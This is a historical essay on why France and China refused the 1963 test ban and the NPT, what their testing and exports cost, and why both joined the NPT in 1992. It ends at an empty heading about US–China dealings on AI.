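On 22 June 1973 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington. It gave the French their best evidence for the claim that the two powers were making other countries' decisions. Under Article IV, if a crisis seemed to risk nuclear war involving either power, the two would "immediately enter into urgent consultations with each other" and make every effort to avert it. The clause expressly covered disputes between countries that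 had not signed. A confrontation between China and India, for example, could lead Washington and Moscow to hold private talks without China or India.

Michel Jobert, who had become France's foreign minister that April, called this a condominium. He objected that the superpowers had appointed themselves judges of crises that might threaten other countries' survival.

The agreement committed the two powers to less than he feared. They had to consult, but not to agree or to impose anything. Article VI preserved the right of self-defence and both powers' obligations to their allies. Brezhnev had originally proposed, in 1972, that the two countries promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other, which would have undermined NATO's threat to use them if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, spent a year making the proposal vaguer. A British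 diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, did much of the drafting, while the French and West German governments heard about the talks late. As in 1963, France had more reason to object to how the United States had consulted it than to the text.

The agreement had its first serious test within four months. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October, and each superpower flew weapons to the side it supported. Jobert told the National Assembly that Brezhnev and Kissinger were shaking hands while sending thousands of tons of arms by air. Kissinger then went to Moscow, where he and Brezhnev agreed on the text of a ceasefire. The Security Council adopted it on 22 October, within hours of receiving it, and China refused to take part in the vote. This was joint rule of a kind, because two governments wrote the terms for a war between other countries and the rest of the Council had almost no time to discuss them.

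But the partnership broke down two days later. As fighting continued, Brezhnev proposed that Soviet and American troops go to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire, and warned that he might have to act alone if Washington refused. This was about as close as the two powers ever came to a real condominium, and the Americans turned it down. They put their forces on alert around the world and told their allies afterwards. Nixon replied to Brezhnev that sending Soviet troops alone would violate the June agreement. In January 1974 Kissinger arranged the separation of the Egyptian and Israeli armies largely without Moscow.

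On 12 November Jobert told the National Assembly that Europe had been treated as a "non-person" during the crisis. The complaint was fair, as the Americans had put bases in Europe on alert before consulting the governments that hosted them. But the alert happened because the superpowers were at odds, and a war between them would have endangered Europeans whether or not the two had signed an agreement to consult.

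The United States and the Soviet Union had similarly mixed rivalry and cooperation during the Vietnam War. While American and Soviet diplomats were drafting the NPT together, North Vietnamese crews were using Soviet missiles to shoot down American aircraft. In May 1972 Nixon mined Haiphong harbour while Soviet ships were in port, and Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later. Hanoi could reasonably conclude that its ally put relations with Washington first, but the Soviets kept sending it weapons.

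The charge of joint rule is therefore largely true of the NPT's drafting. The American and Soviet co-chairmen controlled the text, including which amendments to accept, even if they needed other countries' votes. But the charge is false of world politics in these years. Outside a few nuclear questions, Washington and Moscow could impose terms on others only when they happened to agree, and even on nuclear weapons they could not make France or China sign.

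## What refusal gained and cost, 1963 to 1991

France and China set off 69 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere after the test ban was signed in August 1963, and no other state has openly tested there since. Refusing the NPT gained them less, because the treaty would have let both keep their bombs, but staying out left them freer to decide what nuclear technology to sell and to whom.

### The tests and what they made possible

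The counts below come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The French atmospheric figures include five safety tests, which check that a bomb will not go off by accident.

| Year | France, atmosphere | France, underground | China, atmosphere | China, underground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1963, after 5 August | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
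| 1964 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1965 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1966 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1967 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1968 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1969 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1970 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1971 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1972 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1973 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1974 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1975 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1976 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1978 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 1979 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
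| 1980 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 1981–1985 | 0 | 47 | 0 | 5 |
| 1986–1991 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 46 | 150 | 23 | 13 |

China exploded a thermonuclear bomb on 17 June 1967, in its sixth nuclear test, less than three years after its first. France took eight and a half years to go from its first test to its first thermonuclear explosion. On 24 August 1968, less than two months after the NPT opened for signature, it set off a 2.6-megaton device over Fangataufa atoll in Polynesia.

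Testing bombs of this size underground was possible but very hard. In 1971 the United States had to sink a shaft more than a mile deep on an Alaskan island to set off an explosion of nearly five megatons. Signing the test ban would therefore probably have delayed the French and Chinese hydrogen bombs by some years but not prevented them, since a smaller explosion can show that a design works.

The treaty would have completely ruled out one Chinese test, on 27 October 1966, when China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory and exploded it over the test range at Lop Nor, in Xinjiang. The United States had done much the same over the Pacific in 1962, before it signed the treaty. By the end of 1971 France had nuclear missiles in silos in Provence and aboard a submarine, and later in the decade it put thermonuclear warheads on its submarine missiles.

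France had carried out 13 underground tests in Algeria by early 1966, but after opening its Polynesian site that July, it did not test underground again until 1975. This was partly because it had to leave Algeria by 1967 and needed time to prepare to drill into coral atolls. But France knew how to test underground and still chose to test in the atmosphere while developing its most powerful weapons, which supports its 1963 argument that the test ban burdened newcomers most.

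A French Senate committee concluded in *Indemnisation des victimes des essais nucléaires menés entre 1960 et 1996* (2026) that without the nuclear tests, France would probably not have acquired, under the same conditions, a capability on which its independence and international rank still rest. The committee gave this as a reason why France owed something to the Polynesians.

### Fallout in Polynesia

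In 1963 French officials promised that distance and small bombs would make the Pacific tests safe. The first test, on 2 July 1966, dropped fallout on the inhabited Gambier Islands. In a 2006 study, the French defence ministry estimated that a child aged one or two there received between 3 and 10 millisieverts (mSv), a measure of radiation dose. French law limits the public's exposure from nuclear activities to 1 mSv a year. People receive roughly 2 or 3 mSv a year from natural sources.

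Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed (2021), in *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, disputed the ministry's figures using documents that France had declassified in 2013 and models of how the wind carried radioactive particles. They found that the highest doses from the most important tests may have been 2 to 10 times the official estimates. The official data implied that about 11,000 people had received more than 1 mSv in a year, while the paper's estimate was about 110,000, or some 90% of the population.

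Most of that difference comes from a single explosion, code-named Centaure, in July 1974. Its cloud passed over Tahiti, where most Polynesians lived. France's nuclear safety authority (ASNR) has since estimated the doses by another method, combining measurements from the time with a model of how radioactive material spreads through the environment and into food. *Evaluation de l'exposition radiologique des populations tahitiennes aux retombées atmosphériques* (2025) puts doses over the following year at 0.4 mSv for teenagers and adults in the town of Taravao, the lowest figure, and up to 5.6 mSv for very young children in Hitiaa. Much of the dose came from radioactive iodine in vegetables and milk. The thyroid gland, which absorbs iodine, received between 3 and 59 mSv.

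ASNR estimated average doses, not the worst cases, and warned that only the orders of magnitude were reliable. Its results agree to within an order of magnitude with both the official study and the independent one. That agreement does not settle how many people received more than 1 mSv, because so many were close to it. The 2006 study estimated that adults in the Papeete area, around the capital, received 0.5 mSv. If the true figure was twice that, most of them reached the 1 mSv threshold.

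The French tests in Polynesia seem to have had a small effect on health, at least for thyroid cancer. In *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, de Vathaire, Zidane and colleagues (2023) compared 395 patients with 555 people without the disease and found no clear link between thyroid cancer and radiation dose. Using a standard risk model, they estimated that the tests would cause about 29 extra cases (plausible range 8 to 97) over the exposed population's lifetime, on top of some 1,500 that would have occurred anyway. They cautioned that doses this low make any effect hard to detect, and that they had no access to the local cancer registry for the later cases.

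Nunez, one of their co-authors, notes in *OverView of infectious and non-infectious diseases in French Polynesia in 2025* that thyroid cancer was even more common in New Caledonia, another French Pacific territory, where nobody tested nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the tests were not the main cause of Polynesia's high rate. The comparison does not cover the other cancers on France's compensation list, which now includes 23 in all.

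France passed a compensation law in 2010 but at first rejected about 97% of claims. In 2017 parliament removed an exception for "negligible" risk, and the compensation committee then adopted a threshold of 1 mSv a year, which it applied using dose estimates from the atomic energy commission's 2006 study. The committee said that international experts had validated those estimates, but Philippe and colleagues point out that the experts had assumed the French data and calculations were correct. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale has alleged in a written question that from 2022 the atomic energy commission ran a publicity effort to discredit higher estimates.

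By the end of 2025 France had paid 108 million euros on 1,538 claims from nuclear test victims. On 1 December 2026, more than fifty years after the last atmospheric test, the National Assembly gave final approval to a much more generous law over the government's objections, according to LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026). Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026) reports that claimants will no longer have to prove a minimum dose and that rejected claims will be reopened, though some residence rules in Polynesia will be tighter. Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) puts the possible cost at 2.3 billion euros over 10 to 20 years.

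### Fallout from Lop Nor

China released about twice as much explosive energy into the atmosphere as France did, in half as many tests. Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* gives 21.9 megatons for China and 10 for France. Far less is known about the results of China's tests, because China has not opened its records to outside researchers as France eventually did.

Nobody outside China can yet say how many people China's nuclear tests harmed. Figures from Chinese scientists that reached the United Nations committee on radiation put the average dose in towns several hundred kilometres downwind at well under 1 mSv. That average is a poor guide to doses near the range, which would have been highest. In the late 2000s, the Japanese physicist Jun Takada estimated that fallout may have killed about 190,000 people in Xinjiang, but he relied on a computer model and had no measurements from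 the site, so his figure is little more than a guess.

Some of the fallout travelled much further. After a Chinese test in September 1976, American monitors found radioactive iodine in milk in Pennsylvania. The United States and the Soviet Union had spread fallout over other countries on a larger scale for years before 1963, but they had since stopped.

### Australia and New Zealand go to court

On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each brought a case against France at the International Court of Justice. Australia asked the Court to declare further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific unlawful and to order France to stop. France replied a week later that the Court was "manifestly not competent". According to the Court's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), France appointed no representative, filed no written defence and did not attend the hearings.

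In an interim order on 22 June 1973, the Court said France should avoid tests that deposited radioactive fallout on Australian or New Zealand territory while the cases were pending. France went ahead with 15 tests that July and August and the following summer. Australia reported fresh fallout and called this a deliberate breach of the order. In January 1974 France withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, so that nobody could bring another case on the same basis.

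French policy changed in June 1974. On 8 June the president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions once that summer's test series was over. Two days later, France told New Zealand in a note that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". Australia was not satisfied. Its attorney-general argued that being able to test underground did not commit France to stop testing above ground.

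Over the next few months, France said more clearly that it would stop atmospheric testing. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference on 25 July that he had made it clear this round would be the last. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and confirmed to a journalist that he had left out the qualification "in the normal course of events".

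The Court used these remarks to dispose of both cases on 20 December 1974. The International Court of Justice (1974) held that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound. No other state has to accept the promise or give anything in return, and the promise need not be in writing. A president speaks for his country in foreign affairs, and France must have known that others would rely on what he said. Good faith therefore required France to keep its word, and the judges refused to read into its promise a right to change its mind arbitrarily.

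The Court reasoned that because France now had a duty to stop testing, Australia and New Zealand already had what they wanted and there was nothing left to decide. The vote was nine to six, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of both judgments, *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*. In *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, four of the dissenting judges, including Onyeama and Dillard, rejected the idea that Australia had only wanted the tests to end, since it had also asked for a ruling on whether they were legal.

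The majority never ruled on the merits. *Word Made Law*, a legal commentary on the decision, suggests that France might well have ignored an adverse ruling. This is plausible, since France had already ignored the court's interim order. The judges instead held France to its own promise to end atmospheric tests, which was less than the applicants had asked for but harder for France to defy.

France had refused to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty, yet it ended up with less freedom to change its mind about atmospheric tests in the South Pacific than the states that had signed. A party to the treaty can leave on three months' notice, but the Court recognised no comparable exit from the French promise.

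It is hard to tell how far the lawsuits caused France to move its tests underground. In May 1973 a French minister told parliament that the programme would go ahead whatever Australia said, and a year later the government announced the move. But French statements always gave a technical reason, that the programme had advanced enough to no longer need atmospheric tests. The first underground test in Polynesia came in June 1975, so engineers must have been preparing for some time. The pressure probably did more to turn a technical decision into a public promise than to cause the decision itself.

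France's troubles in the Pacific continued. *Radiological Impact of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa Atolls* describes boycott calls and continued opposition in neighbouring countries. On 10 July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. Greenpeace was about to use the ship to protest against underground tests, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty allows, so the episode resulted from France's testing in the Pacific, not from its refusal to sign.

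### China's slower exit from the atmosphere

China held its first underground test in September 1969 and then carried out 15 more atmospheric tests, including one of about four megatons in November 1976. The last took place on 16 October 1980, sixteen years after its first bomb. Beijing made no promise at the time, but on 21 March 1986 Premier Zhao Ziyang announced that China had not tested in the atmosphere for some years and would not do so again.

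China did not accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so nobody had taken it to court. No judge has ruled on whether Zhao's statement is binding, but under the Court's 1974 reasoning it may still be, because a head of government made it publicly and without conditions.

Both states adopted the main rule of the treaty they had denounced, France after 11 years and China after 17, or 23 if one counts to China's promise to follow it. Each did so after testing the weapons it most wanted. Neither got the limits on the superpowers' arsenals that it had demanded in 1963.

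### Nuclear exports

France had promised in 1968 to behave as the NPT's members would. This meant not helping other countries get a bomb, and supplying non-nuclear states with nuclear material, or equipment for producing it, only under international safeguards. The treaty does not forbid selling safeguarded plants that could later be used in a weapons programme.

France used that gap in the mid-1970s. French firms agreed to build plants in South Korea and Pakistan for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, and France sold Iraq a research reactor that ran on weapon-grade uranium. The deals all came with IAEA safeguards, so they complied with the promise's wording, but they were hard to reconcile with its purpose. Pakistan in particular had obvious reasons to want a bomb after India's 1974 nuclear test.

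Members of the treaty behaved no better. In June 1975 West Germany, which had just ratified it, agreed to sell plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium to Brazil, which had not signed. France was therefore acting much as a commercially minded member would, though such members set a low standard.

The Indian test had alarmed the main exporters. In 1975 seven of them began meeting privately in London, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France was the only one that had not signed the NPT, but the others could hardly leave it out, because customers would have bought from France instead. France helped to write common rules on safeguards and on restraint in selling the most sensitive plants. But it resisted a requirement that buyers open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, and the guidelines the group published in 1978 did not include one.

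France tightened its nuclear export policy over the same period. South Korea dropped its plan for a French reprocessing plant in early 1976 under American pressure. That December France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and in 1978 it backed out of its contract with Pakistan. Work on the Iraqi reactor continued until Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981. De Gaulle had always preferred small meetings of powerful states to treaties that everyone signs, and his successors found it easier to accept limits in a group of seven supplier states that included France.

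China did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, so for years other states had no commitment to hold it to. In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang said in Washington that China did not engage in proliferation or help other countries develop nuclear weapons. China joined the IAEA the same month. Yet American officials believed that in the early 1980s China had given Pakistan a tested bomb design and enough enriched uranium for one or two weapons. Beijing has denied helping Pakistan build a bomb. The evidence became stronger two decades later, when Libya handed over weapon drawings it had bought from a Pakistani network and inspectors found Chinese text among them.

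In 1983 China had also agreed to build a reactor in Algeria, without inspections. The project stayed secret until 1991, and Algeria accepted safeguards only after it became public. The NPT would have barred both that sale and the help for Pakistan. China's own 1963 plan would have banned exporting technical data for making nuclear weapons.

### The effect on the treaties

The Limited Test Ban Treaty held up well despite France and China's refusal to join. It has 116 signatories, and *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among them, all states that might have built a bomb. None left because France and China kept testing. In 1963 some American officials feared that French tests would give Moscow an excuse to withdraw, but Moscow never used them that way. When India tested in 1974, it did so underground.

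There may have been one secret breach of the treaty. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic. No government has officially called it a nuclear explosion, but the Arms Control Association cites strong evidence from independent experts that it was an atmospheric test, probably by Israel with South African help. Both countries had joined the treaty. If the experts are right, Israel and South Africa hid their test, while France and China tested openly as non-members.

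The treaty also achieved most of its health purpose without France and China. Their atmospheric tests released about 32 megatons combined, compared with 247 for the Soviet Union alone. People on Tahiti and in Xinjiang were still exposed to fallout from those tests, but worldwide fallout fell sharply once the two biggest testers had stopped testing in the atmosphere.

By 1990 about 140 states had joined the NPT. Most had no bomb programme and had little to gain by waiting for France or China to join. Membership did not guarantee compliance. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member since 1969, had been secretly working on a bomb. France's absence did leave a gap in the export rules, which the suppliers' group partly closed.

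China did more damage than France, though much of it had little to do with refusing to sign. Its bomb gave India a reason to stay out of the NPT, but the treaty would have recognised that bomb even if China had joined. Membership would, however, have made China's help for Pakistan plainly illegal. A Chinese signature in 1968 might not have stopped that help, but Pakistan's other suppliers and the United States could have cited a treaty obligation against Beijing, instead of only what Zhao had said.

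## Why both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992

France and China never joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but in 1992 both joined the NPT, on the same text they had refused in 1968. It still divided states by whether they had tested a bomb before 1967. Because the treaty had not changed, the reasons for their change lie outside it, and those reasons differed slightly between the two countries.

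### Mitterrand's decision

President François Mitterrand announced the French decision on 3 June 1991 as part of a plan that ranged from chemical weapons to arms sales. The French diplomat Rochereau de la Sabliere (1991) sent the text to the United Nations the same day, in *Letter dated 3 June 1991 from the Charge d'affaires a.i*. In the plan, France said that it "already applies all of the provisions" of the NPT and had decided in principle to sign.

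The plan did not offer any cuts to French weapons. France would take part in nuclear disarmament only on the conditions Mitterrand had set in 1983. The superpowers had to narrow the gap between their arsenals and everyone else's and stop competing in anti-missile, anti-submarine and anti-satellite weapons, and the imbalance of conventional forces in Europe had to shrink. In 1991 France still considered these conditions unmet. It joined the treaty anyway, so superpower disarmament was no longer a precondition for its signature.

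Senator Cabanel's *Rapport sur le projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité* (1992) called accession "un geste essentiellement politique" (an essentially political gesture) with limited effects on France. Le Monde's defence writer Claire Tréan, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991), had likewise expected no new constraint on France, but thought the signature would make French talk of disarmament more credible. France acceded on 3 August 1992.

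France did accept one real limit, on exports. It had long refused to make customers open all their nuclear plants to inspectors, partly because it feared that countries it turned away would trade with one another or with China. On 24 September 1991 it declared that new customers would have to open all their plants. This ruled out new sales of sensitive nuclear goods to India, Pakistan, Algeria, Cuba and Israel, with exceptions for safety equipment. The declaration went further than the NPT, which requires safeguards only on what a supplier exports, but it did not apply to existing contracts.

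### Why France moved in 1991

Having a finished arsenal made the decision easier, but it does not explain the timing. France had put thermonuclear warheads on its submarines in the 1970s, and the NPT would have let it keep them whenever it joined. France stayed out mainly because of the position Armand Bérard had stated in 1968, that the treaty discriminated between states and disarmed nobody. Governments of the right and the left held that position for 23 years.

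That position made less sense as the US–Soviet contest ended. De Gaulle had not wanted to endorse an order managed by two powers, but by the summer of 1991 the Soviet Union was withdrawing its troops from Eastern Europe and would dissolve within months. The old complaint that the superpowers never destroyed a weapon was also out of date, because in 1987 they had agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles.

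France's European partners gave it a more immediate reason to join. *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* (2023), an archive's summary of a British diplomatic record, describes a conversation on 8 May 1991 about French policy, four weeks before the announcement. The French government was deciding whether to join at once or put off the decision until 1994. France was the only one of the European Community's twelve members outside the NPT, and its government worried about being isolated as the Community moved towards a common foreign and security policy.

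This record is better evidence than the public explanations because it shows what officials were thinking before they had a decision to defend. The deputy Deprez asked the government to explain itself that June (*Traite de non-proliferation nucleaire*), and it replied that joining was the logical next step for a country that had long supported the treaty's fundamental principles. That hardly fits the confidential 1968 paper in which the Foreign Ministry accused the treaty's sponsors of legalizing discrimination between states.

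The May record also shows that France could have waited until 1994 to join and still had a voice in the members' 1995 decision on whether to extend the NPT. The Gulf War probably explains why Mitterrand moved sooner. On 29 May President George H. W. Bush had proposed arms control measures for the Middle East, including NPT membership for every state in the region. French officials found the American plan too narrow and published their own worldwide plan five days later. They were also inviting the five permanent members of the Security Council to Paris to discuss restraint in arms sales. France would have had trouble leading such an effort while outside the main arms control treaty, the NPT.

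Iraq's secret nuclear programme matters less than later accounts suggest, because the proof that Iraq, an NPT member, had evaded the treaty's controls came too late to cause the French decision. CEA's *Le contexte international et national* (2026), a history by the French atomic energy commission, calls the Gulf War a turning point because of this proof, but the second inspection team was still arguing with Iraqi officers over access in late June 1991, after Mitterrand's announcement. The war had already made Iraq's weapons a public issue, and the inspectors' findings may have helped the accession bill through parliament. South Africa joined on 10 July, also too late to have prompted the French decision.

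On this evidence, the end of the Cold War removed France's main reason to stay out of the treaty, its European partners gave it a reason to join, and the aftermath of the Gulf War determined when it joined.

### China's announcement

China followed less than ten weeks after France. On 10 August 1991, Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, in Beijing that China had decided in principle to join. According to the Japanese record, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Japan-China Summit Meeting (Arms Control and Disarmament)* (1991), Li made the same claim as Mitterrand, that his country was in effect already carrying out the treaty. The exposure that year of China's secret reactor project in Algeria cast doubt on this claim.

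Li also asked Japan to urge other nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China had made such a promise the first step of its disarmament plan in 1964, but Li now added that "this is not a condition". The Chinese legislature approved accession on 29 December, and China joined on 9 March 1992.

The party leader, Jiang Zemin, still complained about unequal rules. *Cable No. 3008 from Ambassador Hashimoto Hiroshi (China)* (Hashimoto, 1991) records that he quoted to Kaifu the saying about magistrates and lamps that the People's Daily had used against the NPT in 1968. Jiang applied it to limits on conventional arms sales, which China was still resisting. In the same conversation he defended the decision to join the NPT. He said he would have liked a world without nuclear weapons, but "practical matters cannot be settled by idealism".

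### Why China followed

China had been moving towards the non-proliferation system for years. *In the Nuclear Field*, published by China's Foreign Ministry, lists a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, signed in September 1988, and a convention on protecting nuclear material, which China joined in February 1989. Both came before June 1989, when the army killed demonstrators around Tiananmen Square and Western governments imposed sanctions. China's subsequent isolation gave Beijing a strong reason to finish a change of policy that had already begun.

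Kaifu was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit China after the killings, and he had argued within the G7 for easing the sanctions. The Wilson Center's *Kaifu Toshiki's August 1991 Visit to China* reports that the two governments had apparently arranged the NPT pledge beforehand. Jiang told Kaifu that the timing expressed trust in him. The pledge gave a diplomatic success to the government that had done most to end China's isolation. The British prime minister, John Major, arrived three weeks later and discussed the pledge with Li. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, also describe the accession as part of a diplomatic campaign to repair China's image.

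Washington had been asking for the same thing and applying much more pressure. In a letter of July 1991, held in British files on hkintexts, Bush wrote that he had refused export licences for satellite components in April and approved sanctions on two Chinese companies. He had also stopped further exports of satellites and licences for fast computers until China met accepted non-proliferation standards. But these measures were mainly a response to missile sales. Gill and Medeiros recount that China later made promises about missiles in return for an end to sanctions, but nobody has documented a similar bargain over the NPT. American pressure made joining more attractive but probably did not decide the matter alone.

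China's timing best fits a reluctance to be the last outsider. The French announcement left China as the only permanent member of the Security Council that had not accepted the NPT. Two weeks later in Beijing, the American under secretary of state Reginald Bartholomew made this point to reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China May Sign Pact Curbing A-Arms Spread, U.S. Official Says*. South Africa joined in July, and China announced its decision in August. Most other governments had joined long before. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020) counts 97 members at the end of 1975 and 141 at the end of 1990. China claimed to speak for the developing world but was increasingly alone in rejecting a treaty that most developing countries had joined.

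The end of the US–Soviet contest mattered to China too, but differently. Beijing could no longer present the NPT as a treaty imposed by two superpowers when one of them was collapsing. The Soviet decline also made China less useful to Washington as a counterweight to Moscow, which left China more exposed to American sanctions.

China is less likely than France to have joined because its arsenal was finished. Jiang told Kaifu that China's weapons were behind those of the advanced countries, and China went on testing for more than four years after joining. The inspectors' discoveries in Iraq do not seem to have influenced China's decision much. They were public by August, but Li and Jiang did not mention them when they explained the decision to Kaifu.

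Historians have few Chinese documents on the decision, so any ranking of these motives is tentative. Joining changed Chinese behaviour only slowly. A Chinese company later sold Pakistan ring magnets for uranium centrifuges at a plant that was not under safeguards. Beijing promised in May 1996 not to provide such help, after Washington threatened sanctions.

### A rule for joining

Both decisions fit a simple rule. A state joins when *S* + *P* > *C*, where *S* is the value of recognised status, *P* is the penalty for staying out, and *C* is the burden of the treaty's constraints. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their relative size matters.

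| State's position | *S* | *P* | *S* + *P* | *C* | Joins? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested before the cut-off date, arsenal unfinished, many states outside | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | No |
| Tested before the cut-off date, arsenal finished, many states outside | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Tested before the cut-off date, arsenal finished, few states outside | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| First tested after the cut-off date, arsenal finished, few states outside | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 | No |

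The first row describes a state like France or China in 1968. The treaty lets it keep its bombs, but joining would restrict its exports and might add to the pressure to stop tests it still needs. Its leaders also dislike endorsing other people's rules. The drawbacks of joining total 6, twice the benefits.

Once the state has the weapons it wants, pressure over testing matters less, and the disadvantage of joining falls to 3. That only equals the benefit, so the state still has no reason to join. When most of the remaining outsiders join, the penalty for staying out rises from 1 to 3, and joining becomes the better choice. In this example, a finished arsenal makes joining acceptable, but the rise in the penalty determines when the state joins.

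The last row shows how much the cut-off date matters. A state that first tested after 1966 can join only by giving up its weapons, so the more it has built, the more it loses by joining. India, which tested in 1974, is still outside the treaty. South Africa secretly built six bombs but dismantled them before joining in 1991.

A weakness of the rule is that *C* includes the value a government places on its principles, which nobody can observe, so a critic could choose numbers to fit almost any decision. The French case offers some independent evidence. Francis Perrin's note of 1967 listed the practical advantages of joining and found few practical drawbacks, so most of *C* for France in 1968 must have been political. *C* fell as de Gaulle's successors became less attached to his objection and the world he had objected to disappeared.

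### The last French tests

The NPT did not require either country to stop testing. Its preamble recalls the aim of ending all tests, but Cabanel noted that the preamble does not bind states as the articles do, and that it refers to the Moscow treaty, which France had never joined.

Mitterrand suspended French tests on 8 April 1992, four months before France acceded. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in October 1991, and the United States stopped in autumn 1992. Many French officials and conservative politicians disliked Mitterrand's decision. A National Assembly committee concluded in December 1993 that France needed about 20 more tests, half to develop two new warheads and half to calibrate the computer models and laboratory experiments that would replace testing.

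*Nuclear Debates in France* (Yost 1994) reports that some of them suspected the United States of seeking a complete test ban as a way to use non-proliferation to consolidate its lead, since a ban would hamper France, Russia and China more than the United States. This resembled de Gaulle's charge of a US–Soviet condominium, but was directed at the United States alone. The technical argument was reasonable, because the Americans were ahead in maintaining weapons without tests. But the claim about motives was speculation, as it had often been in the 1960s.

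Jacques Chirac, who succeeded Mitterrand in May 1995, announced a final series of nuclear tests the next month, and it began in September. According to CEA's *La signature du TICE par la France* (2026), France had planned eight tests and stopped after the sixth, in January 1996. On 29 January, two days after that test, Chirac told the country that French testing was over for good and that the series had secured a reliable and modern defence.

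France had meanwhile become a leading advocate of a complete ban. In August 1995, before its last test series began, it told the Geneva negotiators that the treaty should forbid every nuclear explosion, however small. The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last* reported that this would include low-yield tests that Britain, Russia and the American military wanted to keep. The proposal was good for disarmament and also suited France. Once France had the data from its last series, it would lose little from a full ban, which would also stop other nuclear powers from continuing with small explosions. De Gaulle had remarked on this superpower habit in 1963.

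France signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. France and Britain ratified it on the same day in April 1998, the first nuclear-weapon states to do so.

### China signs but does not ratify

China kept testing while the other four nuclear-weapon states paused, and after January 1996 it was the only one still testing. Japan froze grant aid after a Chinese test in 1995, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about possible environmental damage from the Lop Nor range. Some analysts thought China had cancelled a test that autumn to avoid losing more Japanese aid.

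China held its last announced test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Qin, 1996) conveyed the government's statement to the United Nations. The statement described the decision partly as a response to the appeal of the many states without nuclear weapons, and repeated much of what China had demanded in the 1960s, from no-first-use pledges to a complete prohibition. China had once refused to stop testing until others made concessions, but this time it stopped before appealing to them.

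China signed the CTBT on 24 September, the second country to do so after the United States. This was a larger concession than joining the NPT because, as Gill and Medeiros point out, China had never before agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons capabilities under verification. Its weapons scientists and armed forces had deep misgivings, because they had far fewer tests to draw on than the Americans or Russians. Gill and Medeiros think that international pressure and concern for China's image overcame these misgivings. Opposing the treaty would have put China at odds with nearly all developing countries, after decades of claiming to be on their side on the issue.

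China has still not ratified the CTBT, which enters into force only when 44 named states have done so. The United States, another of the 44, has not ratified it either, because its Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. In September 2026 the Russian Foreign Ministry counted 179 ratifications among 188 signatories and blamed Washington first for the delay, according to Sputnik's *俄外交部：因美國等一些國家立場，《全面禁止核試驗條約》生效前景不明* (2026). Beijing says it supports the treaty's aims, but it probably sees little point in ratifying alone, since that would not bring the treaty into force or bind the United States.

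As signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, France and China are expected not to defeat its purpose. But that treaty is not in force, and neither country joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, so neither is party to any general test ban now in effect.

Whether the CTBT is in force now matters in practice. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing in late 2025. In February 2026 Washington accused China of holding a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The organisation that runs the CTBT's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events in China on 22 June that year, but could not determine their cause from its data. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation "entirely groundless" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press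 Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026). The CTBT provides for on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but only once it is in force.

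## What excluded states say about US–China dealings on AI

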